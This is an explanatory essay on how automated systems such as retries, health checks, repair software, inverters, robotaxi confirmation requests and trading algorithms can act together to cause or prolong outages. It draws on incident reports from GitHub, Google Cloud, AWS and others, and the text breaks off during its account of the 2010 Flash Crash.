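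GitHub, where many software developers store and test their code, had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026. It began at 13:28 UTC, when traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States, according to the incident report GitHub posted that day (GitHub, 2026).

Network traffic for a service there passes through a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the service. One sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests. More capacity would have relieved it, but the autoscaling policy tracked the service's load and not the sidecar's limits, so the autoscaler didn't respond correctly. *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a related problem at Slack in 2021. A service can be fully occupied waiting for slow replies while its processors are nearly idle, so an autoscaler that tracks processor use won't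 add servers.

The overload spread until four load-balancer nodes had exhausted their limits on network flows. GitHub's login checks depended on those nodes, so the congestion caused failures across many products. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of archive and raw-file downloads. Retries then overloaded the internal load balancers further.

Engineers moved some of the failing traffic to a data centre in Northern Virginia. They also paused the load-balancing software on all four saturated nodes at once, which let most products recover immediately. By 16:36, most services were working again.

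Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took much longer to recover. Programs that use it need temporary credentials, called tokens, from the Copilot Token Service. Slow replies from one internal address had triggered a hidden bug in the code editor VS Code, so that a single failed token operation could generate many more requests than before. Traffic to the token service rose from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. A tenfold increase corresponds to an r of about 9, so the service would have needed capacity for roughly ten times its normal traffic to catch up by itself. It didn't fully recover until 21:02.

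Those last four and a half hours fit the description of a metastable failure well. The saturated load balancers had recovered, but the clients' own requests kept the token service overloaded. The first three hours are harder to classify, because the traffic peak may have continued for much of that time. Hochstein points out that the public account does not specify whether traffic rose suddenly or gradually.

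The editors' behaviour was also a correlated response, since many copies of one program reacted in the same way to the same slow replies. Because of the bug, it was partly a common-cause failure too. But retries from GitHub's gateways, which pass requests on to internal services, also worsened the overload, and GitHub reported no bug in the gateways.

Hochstein (2026) observes in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* that GitHub could not fix every copy of VS Code during an outage, so its engineers had to act on the server side. They reduced the gateways' retries, which required a code change, and by 19:13 they had seen some improvement. They also had the load balancers refuse token requests with an error code, then let traffic back in gradually, site by site. Refusing requests immediately probably helped because slow replies had triggered the bug.

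In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov called the outage a capacity failure and said that no code or configuration change had caused it. Monthly commits (saved code changes) had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. The incident report, however, attributes the outage to a misconfigured autoscaling policy. Both accounts can be true if the policy had been wrong for some time but did no harm until traffic exceeded the sidecar's capacity. Hochstein similarly argues that large systems always contain many defects and usually keep running. By that reasoning, a faulty policy can't explain an outage without the traffic and retries it interacted with.

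GitHub had two other outages that month with some of the same features. In its August availability report, GitHub (2026) says a routine deployment on the 6th briefly reduced the capacity of the service that starts automated jobs. Engineers reversed the deployment and confirmed that its contents were not the cause. As the core services recovered, the machines that run the jobs got stuck retrying jobs that were no longer valid, and the backlog became self-reinforcing. That outage lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. On the 26th, engineers throttled incoming work to relieve an overloaded database, but at first they set the limit slightly too high to protect it fully.

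Retries can also delay the discovery of a fault. In August 2025, connections between GitHub's load balancers and search servers became unreliable, but retries hid the problem at first. The queues of retries later overwhelmed the load balancers, and up to 75% of searches failed (GitHub, 2025).

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 began as a common-cause failure, and the repair then set off a correlated response. Google's full incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within its quota. Every region runs its own copies of Service Control, which read their policies from a regional database. Google copies policy changes to all regions within seconds to keep quotas the same worldwide.

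On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, which should confine a bad release to a few places. But the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

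Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes of the start of the incident, they had used the new check's off switch to disable it everywhere. Smaller regions began to recover first.

In some of the larger regions, including the one in the central United States, the many copies of Service Control all restarted and sent requests to the same policy database at once, which overloaded it. They did not use randomised backoff, a growing and partly random delay between attempts that would have spread the load. Recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers limited how many copies could start at a time and sent some of the traffic to other databases. In a preliminary account, Google (2025) put the end of the incident at 13:49, an hour after all the other regions had recovered.

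The database in the central region stayed overloaded long after the off switch had removed the original fault. This looks like a metastable failure, although Google doesn't describe the whole feedback loop. The missing backoff suggests that copies that failed to load their policies kept retrying, which kept the database too busy to serve them. Amazon's system for leasing servers collapsed in a similar way four months later.

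The outage also cut off some of the signals people needed to respond to it. Google's public status system was down, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Google promised to add randomised backoff across its systems and to spread policy data in stages, with time to detect errors. It also said it would change Service Control so that requests still go through when a check fails.

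Google could end its overload by slowing the restarts because it controlled every copy of Service Control. GitHub did not control the editors on its customers' computers, so it could only change how its own servers responded to them.

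## Automated repair that removes healthy capacity

Automated repair can overload a service by removing healthy machines, rather than by adding work as retries do. It usually removes them because a health check has failed for some reason other than a fault in the machine.

### How false alarms lead to real overload

A health check tests a server together with everything between it and the program that checks it. When a check fails, the server may have crashed, the network between them may be down, or the checker may be too busy to process the answer in time. The checker records the same failure in all three cases, but taking the server out of service helps only in the first.

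Repair software can rarely wait for a diagnosis. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's cloud marks a machine as unhealthy when a central controller stops receiving its heartbeat, a regular signal that the machine is running. Hardware faults, software bugs and network problems can all stop the heartbeat. Finding the cause can take hours or days, so the software has to choose between rebooting the machine and moving its customers' work elsewhere before anyone knows what is wrong.

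Suppose a separate health checker loses its connection to five of the ten checkout servers, although customers' requests still reach all ten. Each server can handle 100 requests a second, and 600 arrive. The load balancer stops using the five healthy servers that the checker can't reach, so the other five get 120 requests a second each. The overload makes them too slow to answer their own health checks, and the load balancer drops them as well.

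Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a safeguard for this situation, which it calls failing open. If every server fails its check, the load balancer sends requests to all of them anyway. In the example, each server then gets 60 requests a second again, and the five overloaded servers recover. But once they pass their checks, the load balancer again drops the five servers the checker can't reach, and the overload returns. The cycle continues until someone repairs the checker's connection. The safeguard also doesn't apply if only nine servers fail, and the tenth then gets all 600 requests a second.

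The number of checks that fail together helps identify the cause. If each server is independently down 1% of the time, five or more of the ten will be down together for less than a second a year. Suppose the checker's connection to five of them is down 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. When those five checks fail at once, a connection fault is thousands of times more likely than five independent server failures. When a single check fails, a broken server is the more likely explanation. Servers can also fail together for a shared reason, such as a bad software release on half of them. Removing that half would be right only if the other half can carry the load.

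Some health checks make simultaneous failure more likely. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes among liveness checks, which test whether a server responds at all; local checks, which test the server's own condition; and dependency checks, which test the other systems it needs. A dependency check catches more faults than a liveness check, but a fault in a shared database can make every server that uses it fail the check at once.

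*Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer*, by the software company Cloudsoft, describes a small case. An application's health check required an answer from its database. The database slowed under very heavy load, the checks timed out, and the load balancer removed the application servers while an autoscaler replaced them. The application was completely unavailable for a few minutes, during which the load on the database fell to zero. The checks then passed, customers returned, and the cycle began again. The alert required 15 minutes of downtime, longer than each cycle, so it never paged anyone. Failing open would not have been enough, since the autoscaler was also destroying the servers.

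Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2013), in *Failure Recovery*, found that recovery mechanisms often amplified or prolonged major cloud outages. In a Microsoft data centre in March 2011, a bug left finished jobs in a queue. After an upgrade, servers tried to process all the old jobs at once and became too busy to respond, so the failure detector classed them as dead. Other servers began making new copies of the data that the "dead" servers held. The copying overloaded these servers, and the detector soon classed them as dead too.

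Guo and colleagues propose that recovery software follow the medical rule of first doing no harm, which sometimes means doing nothing. They would keep automated recovery, because without it faults would go unaddressed. They suggest that the software assess the state of the whole system before acting, but concede that in a complex system it may never have enough information to do so.

### The Amazon outage of 19–20 October 2025

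An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region lasted from 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 PM the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes it in enough detail for readers to follow the automation step by step.

#### The empty address record

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the numeric addresses of servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records because they point to a large and changing group of load balancers.

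Two kinds of program keep the records current. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers' health and capacity and regularly produces a new plan for sharing traffic among them. Three DNS Enactors, each in a separate part of the region, apply the plans. They work independently so that the others can continue if one fails. The outage began with an unlucky interaction between two Enactors, labelled A and B.

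1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then began updating DynamoDB's endpoints, the named addresses that programs connect to. Unusual delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of these to every endpoint.
3. Enactor B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
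4. At about the same time, Enactor A reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every address for the endpoint and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update.

New connections to DynamoDB through that endpoint failed immediately. Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 AM.

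This first stage was a bug in which two agents took different actions that happened to conflict, rather than a correlated response. It does show a limit of redundancy. Having three Enactors protects against the loss of one, but all three depended on the same records and none could repair them.

#### The leases that kept expiring

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager to manage its physical servers. The manager holds a lease on each server and maintains it by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed when DynamoDB became unreachable, and leases expired across the region over the next two and a half hours.

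The physical servers were fine, and virtual machines already running on them were unaffected. But EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server that has no lease, so customers who requested new ones got an insufficient-capacity error. This was the same kind of false alarm as in the checkout example, on a much larger scale.

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it fits the description of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several other measures, they throttled incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the manager's host machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

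#### The flapping health checks

New virtual machines could now start, but some had no working network connection. Network Manager, the program that sends each new machine its network settings, had built up a large backlog overnight, and its delays lasted until 10:36 AM.

These delays affected Network Load Balancer, a service that AWS customers and other AWS services use to distribute traffic. Its health-check system put new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancer's own machines and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failing and passing, which engineers call flapping. Each failure removed capacity from DNS, and the next success put it back.

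The flapping also increased the load on the health-check system, which slowed down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover between Availability Zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. Failover took still more capacity out of service for load balancers that spanned several zones. Applications had connection errors if the remaining capacity couldn't carry their traffic.

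AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought all the available healthy capacity back and resolved the connection errors. Errors in AWS's service for issuing temporary security credentials had been rising since 8:31 AM because of the failed health checks, and the service was back to normal by 9:59 AM. Engineers turned failover on again at 2:09 PM, shortly after EC2 had recovered. During the four and a half hours it was off, customers would have had less protection if a zone had really failed.

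Other automation reacted to the same signals in ways that were harder to undo. From 7:04 AM, it responded to failed load-balancer checks by terminating virtual machines that ran parts of Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Turning off failover could return removed machines to service, but terminated ones had to be replaced. EC2 was still having trouble starting replacements, so Lambda did not have enough capacity again until 11:27 AM.

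Redshift, a data-analysis service, had a similar problem. When the credentials on its machines expired, its automation tried to replace the machines. No replacements were available, so the affected clusters got stuck partway through replacement and customers couldn't query them. AWS finished restoring the clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it repaired DynamoDB's records.

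| Time (Pacific) | Automation | Signal | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DNS Enactors | Age of the plans | Applied an old plan, then deleted it | Harmful: DynamoDB lost its addresses |
| After 11:48 PM | Support site failover | Failure in the region | Moved the site to another region | Worked, but bad account data then locked users out |
| 11:48 PM to 2:24 AM | Lease manager | Failed state checks | Let leases expire | Harmful: healthy servers became unavailable for new work |
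| From 2:25 AM | Lease manager | Missing leases | Tried to renew them all | Harmful until engineers throttled the work |
| Before 6:45 AM | Redshift host replacement | Expired credentials | Began replacing machines | Harmful: left clusters unusable |
| From 5:30 AM | Load-balancer health checks | Alternating check results | Removed and restored capacity | Harmful: removed healthy machines |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring | Health-check failures | Alerted engineers | Helpful |
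| From 7:04 AM | Termination of Lambda machines | Failed load-balancer checks | Terminated machines | Harmful: left Lambda short of capacity |
| Until 9:36 AM | Zone failover | Delayed health checks | Took zones' capacity out of service | Harmful: reduced capacity further |

The failovers come closest to a correlated response, because load balancers serving different customers relied on the same health-check system and reacted to its delays in the same way. AWS doesn't say how many failed over, so the size of the combined response is unknown.

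#### The changes Amazon announced

AWS turned off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide and announced several changes:

- Before turning the DNS automation back on, it would fix the conflict between Enactors and add protections against incorrect plans.
- It would limit how much capacity a single Network Load Balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover.
- It would add tests of the lease manager's recovery process to its existing tests at large scale.
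- It would improve the throttling in the systems that distribute EC2's data, so that they accept less new work when their queues are long.

Of the changes, the limit on removals most directly addresses false alarms. It works whether or not the health checks are right, so nobody has to diagnose the fault first. But it can also make a load balancer keep sending some traffic to a zone that really has failed. The limit applies to each load balancer separately, and AWS mentions no limit on how much they can remove together.

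### Three earlier outages

The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021 began with a maintenance command meant to assess the capacity of the network between the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command disconnected all of them, and a bug prevented an audit tool from stopping it. Facebook's DNS servers sit in smaller sites, which announce their location to the rest of the internet. Each site withdraws its announcement if it can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because the others can take over. But with the whole network down, every site withdrew at once, making working DNS servers unreachable. Users couldn't have loaded Facebook without its data centres anyway, so the withdrawal probably did most of its damage by slowing the repair. The loss of DNS broke many of the tools engineers use to investigate outages, and some engineers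 had to travel to the data centres and get through physical security. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* describes the company as "off the grid" for several hours.

Amazon's outage of April 2011 involved EBS, a service that provides virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps copies of each on more than one machine. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) traces the outage to a botched network change that cut many storage machines off from each other. A machine that loses contact with its partner treats the partner as failed and looks for space to make a new copy, which normally takes milliseconds. When engineers restored the network, a large number of machines began searching at once and used up the free space. The old copies still took up space because machines kept them until new ones were complete. About 13% of the volumes in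 the affected zone became stuck. The machines kept searching without long enough pauses, which exposed a bug that crashed some of them and created more demand for copies. Engineers stopped the spread after almost 11 hours by blocking the pointless searches, then had to bring in hardware from elsewhere in the region. AWS could not fully restore 0.07% of the zone's volumes. It promised more spare capacity, longer pauses between searches, and software that would first try to reconnect with the old copies.

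A false diagnosis can also spread a real fault to healthy machines. On 29 February 2012, software inside new virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud tried to create a certificate valid until 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist, and shut down. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) explains that after three failed starts, each with a 25-minute timeout, the host classed its hardware as faulty. Azure then recreated the server's virtual machines on other servers, where they failed in the same way. To limit the spread, each cluster of about 1,000 servers stopped all automatic healing and alerted staff once enough of its servers had been classed as faulty. Some clusters reached this limit after exactly 75 minutes, and engineers found the bug within another hour and a half. The engineers later made the disruption worse by pushing an incompatible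 update to every server in seven clusters at once, which cut off virtual machines that had been working.

### Successful repairs and the evidence from postmortems

These cases can show how automated repair goes wrong but not how often, because they all come from accounts of failures, and successful repairs are seldom written up. AWS, for example, commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact. Its list has 18 entries between April 2011 and October 2025, a little over one a year, although its automation acts constantly.

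The same bias affects larger collections. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) searched more than 10,000 public incident reports for terms such as "self-healing" and "load balancing", and narrowed the results to 189 incidents involving automation. People had to intervene in 75% of them. Incidents that automation resolves by itself are much less likely to lead to a public report, so the 75% figure isn't a failure rate for automation in general.

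Operators' own figures are far more favourable. Facebook introduced an automated repair service, FBAR, in 2011, and says it takes faulty servers out of production every day without human intervention, "making isolated failures a nonissue". In an early account, Facebook estimated that FBAR did the work of about 200 system administrators, although two engineers maintained it.

The best numbers are for Facebook's network equipment. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a dissertation based on the company's records, reports that in April 2018 automation fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that connect racks of servers and 99.5% in the switches one level up. The rate was lower, at 75%, for the core devices that link data centres because many ran other companies' software that was incompatible with the repair system.

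Most of these repairs were simple. Half consisted of turning a network port off and on again, and about a third restarted a service that backs up settings. At least 8.5% involved collecting details and passing the problem to a technician, so some problems counted as fixed may not have been fixed by the automation alone. A rack switch waited a day on average for a repair that took three seconds. Automation that can wait that long is unlikely to act on hundreds of machines in the same minute, and a temporary network problem has time to clear first. Facebook can also cap the number of servers FBAR has under repair at any one time (Facebook, 2020).

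Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, reports similar figures for AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in Microsoft's Azure network. The agents resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those repairs affected customers. Malik doesn't say how many incidents there were, so it isn't clear how many opportunities there were for a rare, large failure.

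Average success rates are a poor measure of the risk of that kind of failure. Suppose a system makes 1,000 repairs a month, 50 of them unnecessary, on a service that can spare 20 machines. Customers never notice the 50 mistakes if they are spread over the month, but the service goes down if one false signal causes them all in the same minute. The success rate is 95% either way. The good figures are consistent with the outages, because Facebook's claim is about isolated failures and the outages began when many checks failed together.

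Another study suggests that many alerts need no repair. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models. In 75 (48%), staff only monitored the situation because the problem was temporary or healed itself. Restarts resolved 9% of incidents and rerouting traffic resolved 4.5%. A script that restarted servers at every incident would have done so needlessly in nearly half. However, automation may have fixed some of the problems that "healed themselves", and those should count as its successes.

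Postmortems also miss small harms. Microsoft's older automatic policy for unresponsive machines waited for a set time and then rebooted them. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a model that used more information to choose between rebooting a machine and moving its work. The new system cut the average downtime of customers' virtual machines by 53% and the rate of interruptions, meaning forced resets by the repair software, by 49.5%. The extra downtime and resets under the old policy, a few minutes at a time across a huge fleet, would rarely justify a public report, and the brief, repeated outages at Cloudsoft didn't even trigger an alert.

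The bias therefore runs in both directions, and the total harm depends heavily on rare events. After the October 2025 outage, the consultant Roman Siewko argued that people should weigh the outage against years of near-silent reliability. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reports his availability figures for AWS as 99.84% over one year and 99.95% over five. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the latest year and 22 hours over five years, so a single outage of about 15 hours would account for most of the five-year total.

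We lack a figure for how often automated repair succeeds when many checks fail at once, but Amazon's 2011 outage gives a partial answer. Some customers had paid for databases with a second copy in another zone, and AWS's automation was supposed to switch to that copy if the first failed. It didn't switch for 2.5% of these databases in the region. AWS doesn't say how many needed to switch, so the failure rate among those could be higher. A bug had left the first copy in a state where switching automatically might have lost data, so the automation didn't switch and an engineer had to decide what to do.

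## The same rule in every device: power grids, robotaxis and markets

Correlated responses also occur in power grids, vehicle fleets and financial markets, as in these four cases.

| Case | Signal | Rule | How many | Combined effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German solar plants | Grid frequency of 50.2 hertz | Switch off immediately | Hundreds of thousands of plants | Possible loss of several times the grid's reserve | Different thresholds, then gradual reductions |
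| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Three voltage dips in a minute | Move to backup power | Probably hundreds of power units | About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid | Rules for staying connected, mostly still pending |
| Waymo cars, 2025 | Dark traffic signals | Ask a person when unsure | More than 1,500 stalled cars | Backlog of requests and blocked streets | Fewer requests and better triage |
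| US markets, 2010 | Rapidly falling price | Stop buying, or sell | An unknown share of about 250 firms | Buy orders almost disappeared | Short automatic pauses |

### Germany's solar inverters

European power grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power plants generate more than customers use and falls when they generate less, so any plant can detect a surplus from its own connection. In 2005 and 2006, Germany began requiring plants on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The inverter, which converts a solar plant's output into the grid's alternating current, carries out the rule. The rule works well for one plant, because a grid with a surplus needs less generation. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, notes that solar power played a negligible role when the rule began.

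Solar capacity then grew while the rule stayed the same. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), compares the capacity at risk to that of 9 to 13 large power plants. The reserve that balances the connected European grid can cover a loss of up to 3 gigawatts. If a large plant produces about 1 gigawatt, the inverters could have removed three to four times as much power as the reserve can cover.

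Suppose solar plants are generating 10 gigawatts and a surplus of 2 gigawatts pushes frequency up to their shutoff threshold of 50.2 hertz. All the plants switch off, which turns the surplus into a shortage of 8 gigawatts. The plants removed five times the original surplus, which is a gain of 5 in the gain model. If a surplus of 1 gigawatt were enough to reach the threshold, the shortage would be 9 gigawatts, because the plants' response doesn't depend on the size of the surplus.

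Suppose the same plants are spread evenly over ten thresholds. Once the first two groups switch off, removing 2 gigawatts, frequency stops rising and the other 8 gigawatts stay connected. This works as long as each group switches off before frequency climbs to the next threshold.

Germany made this change in its existing plants under an ordinance that took effect in July 2012 and allowed three years for the work. Local grid operators had to retrofit around 315,000 plants and pay for the work. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) had estimated the cost at 65 to 175 million euros, or very roughly 200 to 550 euros a plant. pv magazine (2014) reported that technicians had retrofitted 200,000 plants by August 2014. The work had fallen behind schedule because it involved so many grid operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers.

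The ordinance exempted plants of 10 kilowatts or less, about the size of a home's rooftop system. Older exempt plants presumably still switch off at 50.2 hertz, which is tolerable if their combined output stays within the reserve. Devices in a fleet can therefore share a threshold as long as their total capacity is limited.

pv Europe explains that newer inverters reduce their output more as frequency rises, so the response matches the size of the surplus. Every inverter can then follow the same rule without overshooting. The old rule never caused a blackout in Germany, so the estimate of its danger is based on calculation.

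### Northern Virginia's data centres

A grid can also lose many customers at once. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid in Northern Virginia, where many data centres are close together. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

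At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protection equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls then switched it back on, because many line faults are temporary. This is the grid's version of a retry, and it failed here because the fault was permanent. The controls made three attempts at each end of the line, and only the first happened at both ends together, so the line had six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

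Data centres have backup power systems that take over as soon as voltage drops. Most battery systems return the load to the grid when voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule makes sense for a single building, because its batteries last only a short time and repeated dips may mean a longer failure is coming.

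At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC doesn't say how many devices acted. If they were all centralised battery units, which typically handle 2 to 5 megawatts each, there would have been about 250 to 630 of them.

The loss caused no serious trouble on the grid. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment.

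Neither the line's controls nor the data centres' had malfunctioned. According to NERC's timings, if the second and third rounds of reconnection had come about 45 seconds later, no more than two dips would have fallen within any one minute. NERC recommends that utilities consider data centres' sensitivity when they configure these controls, though a longer wait would delay the line's return after a temporary fault.

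Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. In Savalia's account, the data-centre industry was too small to affect the grid when it set its equipment to protect its own computers, and it then copied the same designs from campus to campus. Protection engineers normally stagger settings so that the device closest to a fault acts first and the others wait, but nobody had done this across the region's data centres.

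#### The larger event of July 2026

A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts. On 22 July 2026, a much larger one followed a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, says 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected first. With less power flowing, voltage rose, causing a second group of data centres to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two groups.

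The first group left in a correlated response to the fault, and the second left in a cascade. The three-dip rule probably can't explain the first group, because Savalia describes only one fault. Removing that rule everywhere would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows. That margin may shrink as more large computing sites connect. PJM has about 10 gigawatts of them now, and the July event involved the equivalent of nearly two-fifths of that total. It expects to add as much as 30 gigawatts by 2030 (PJM, 2026). David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called this way of operating "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

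#### What regulators have required

NERC initially relied on recommendations. In May 2026 it issued its highest-level alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven actions for grid operators and planners. They include collecting data centres' protection settings, studying which faults could remove a large amount of demand, and installing equipment to record what happens. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert carries no penalty for failing to take the actions. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the urgency comes from the speed of these drops in demand, which happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

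Binding rules began to follow that summer. On 1 August, Texas began requiring data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances (to "ride through" faults). On 16 July, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The draft passed NERC's final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). It covers computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

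*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. NERC's first set of standards was not due to include ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. PJM's own proposal includes them, and it would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM says these requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

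A ride-through requirement differs from Germany's first fix because it moves the point at which devices disconnect without necessarily making that point vary between devices. If every data centre met only the minimum requirement, a fault just beyond the new limit could still disconnect them all at once. Such faults should be much rarer, but the loss would be larger.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

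On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also send a remote employee a request to confirm that its choice is safe.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that the outage caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, creating a backlog that delayed responses and added to congestion. Waymo eventually suspended service, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to depots in waves.

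SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

These figures don't give a failure rate. The 7,000 crossings are a count of successes, and Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars made or how many employees were available to answer them.

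Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. For one uncertain car, asking a person is probably the safest choice. But the cars shared the employees' time, just as the ten checkout servers shared a database, and the outage made many cars request confirmation at once.

Suppose the remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute, and 1,500 cars each make one request for every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, they would make 150 requests a minute. The backlog grows until about 700 cars are waiting. The other 800 are driving and make 80 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle. Each car then waits almost nine minutes for an answer.

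The same staff could easily handle an outage affecting 500 cars, which would make only 50 requests a minute. This fits Waymo's statement that its approach had worked in smaller outages. With 1,500 cars, halving each car's request rate would reduce demand from 150 to 75 requests a minute and make waits far shorter.

Real traffic could make the delays worse than in this example. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have needed to free one particular car before they could help those behind it, which is difficult if the system handles each request independently of where the cars are. Before Waymo published its account, Smith also suggested that poor handling of a long queue could add to the delays caused by the staff shortage.

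Waymo apologised at a hearing held by city supervisors on 2 March 2026. The surge in requests had also slowed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach the company, which delayed the people trying to clear the stalled cars. One response to the city took almost an hour.

Waymo is giving its cars more information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It told the hearing that it had also adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. But its representatives declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had per car, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

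Reducing requests should relieve the bottleneck, but it also removes some human checks during an unusual event. If the new driving rule is wrong for some intersections, every car will have the same fault. Better triage keeps those checks, though it can't make up for a severe shortage of staff.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Inverters and robotaxis may run identical software, but traders work for competing firms and write their own rules. On 6 May 2010, their similar reactions to falling prices still helped cause the Flash Crash, a crash in US markets that lasted about 36 minutes.

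The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official report, by staff of two US regulators, traces the start to 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the report's main findings.

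High trading volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, can also raise volume by passing the same contracts among themselves. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A rule to sell 9% of volume sells eight times as fast when volume is eight times as high, even if no more investors want to own the contracts.

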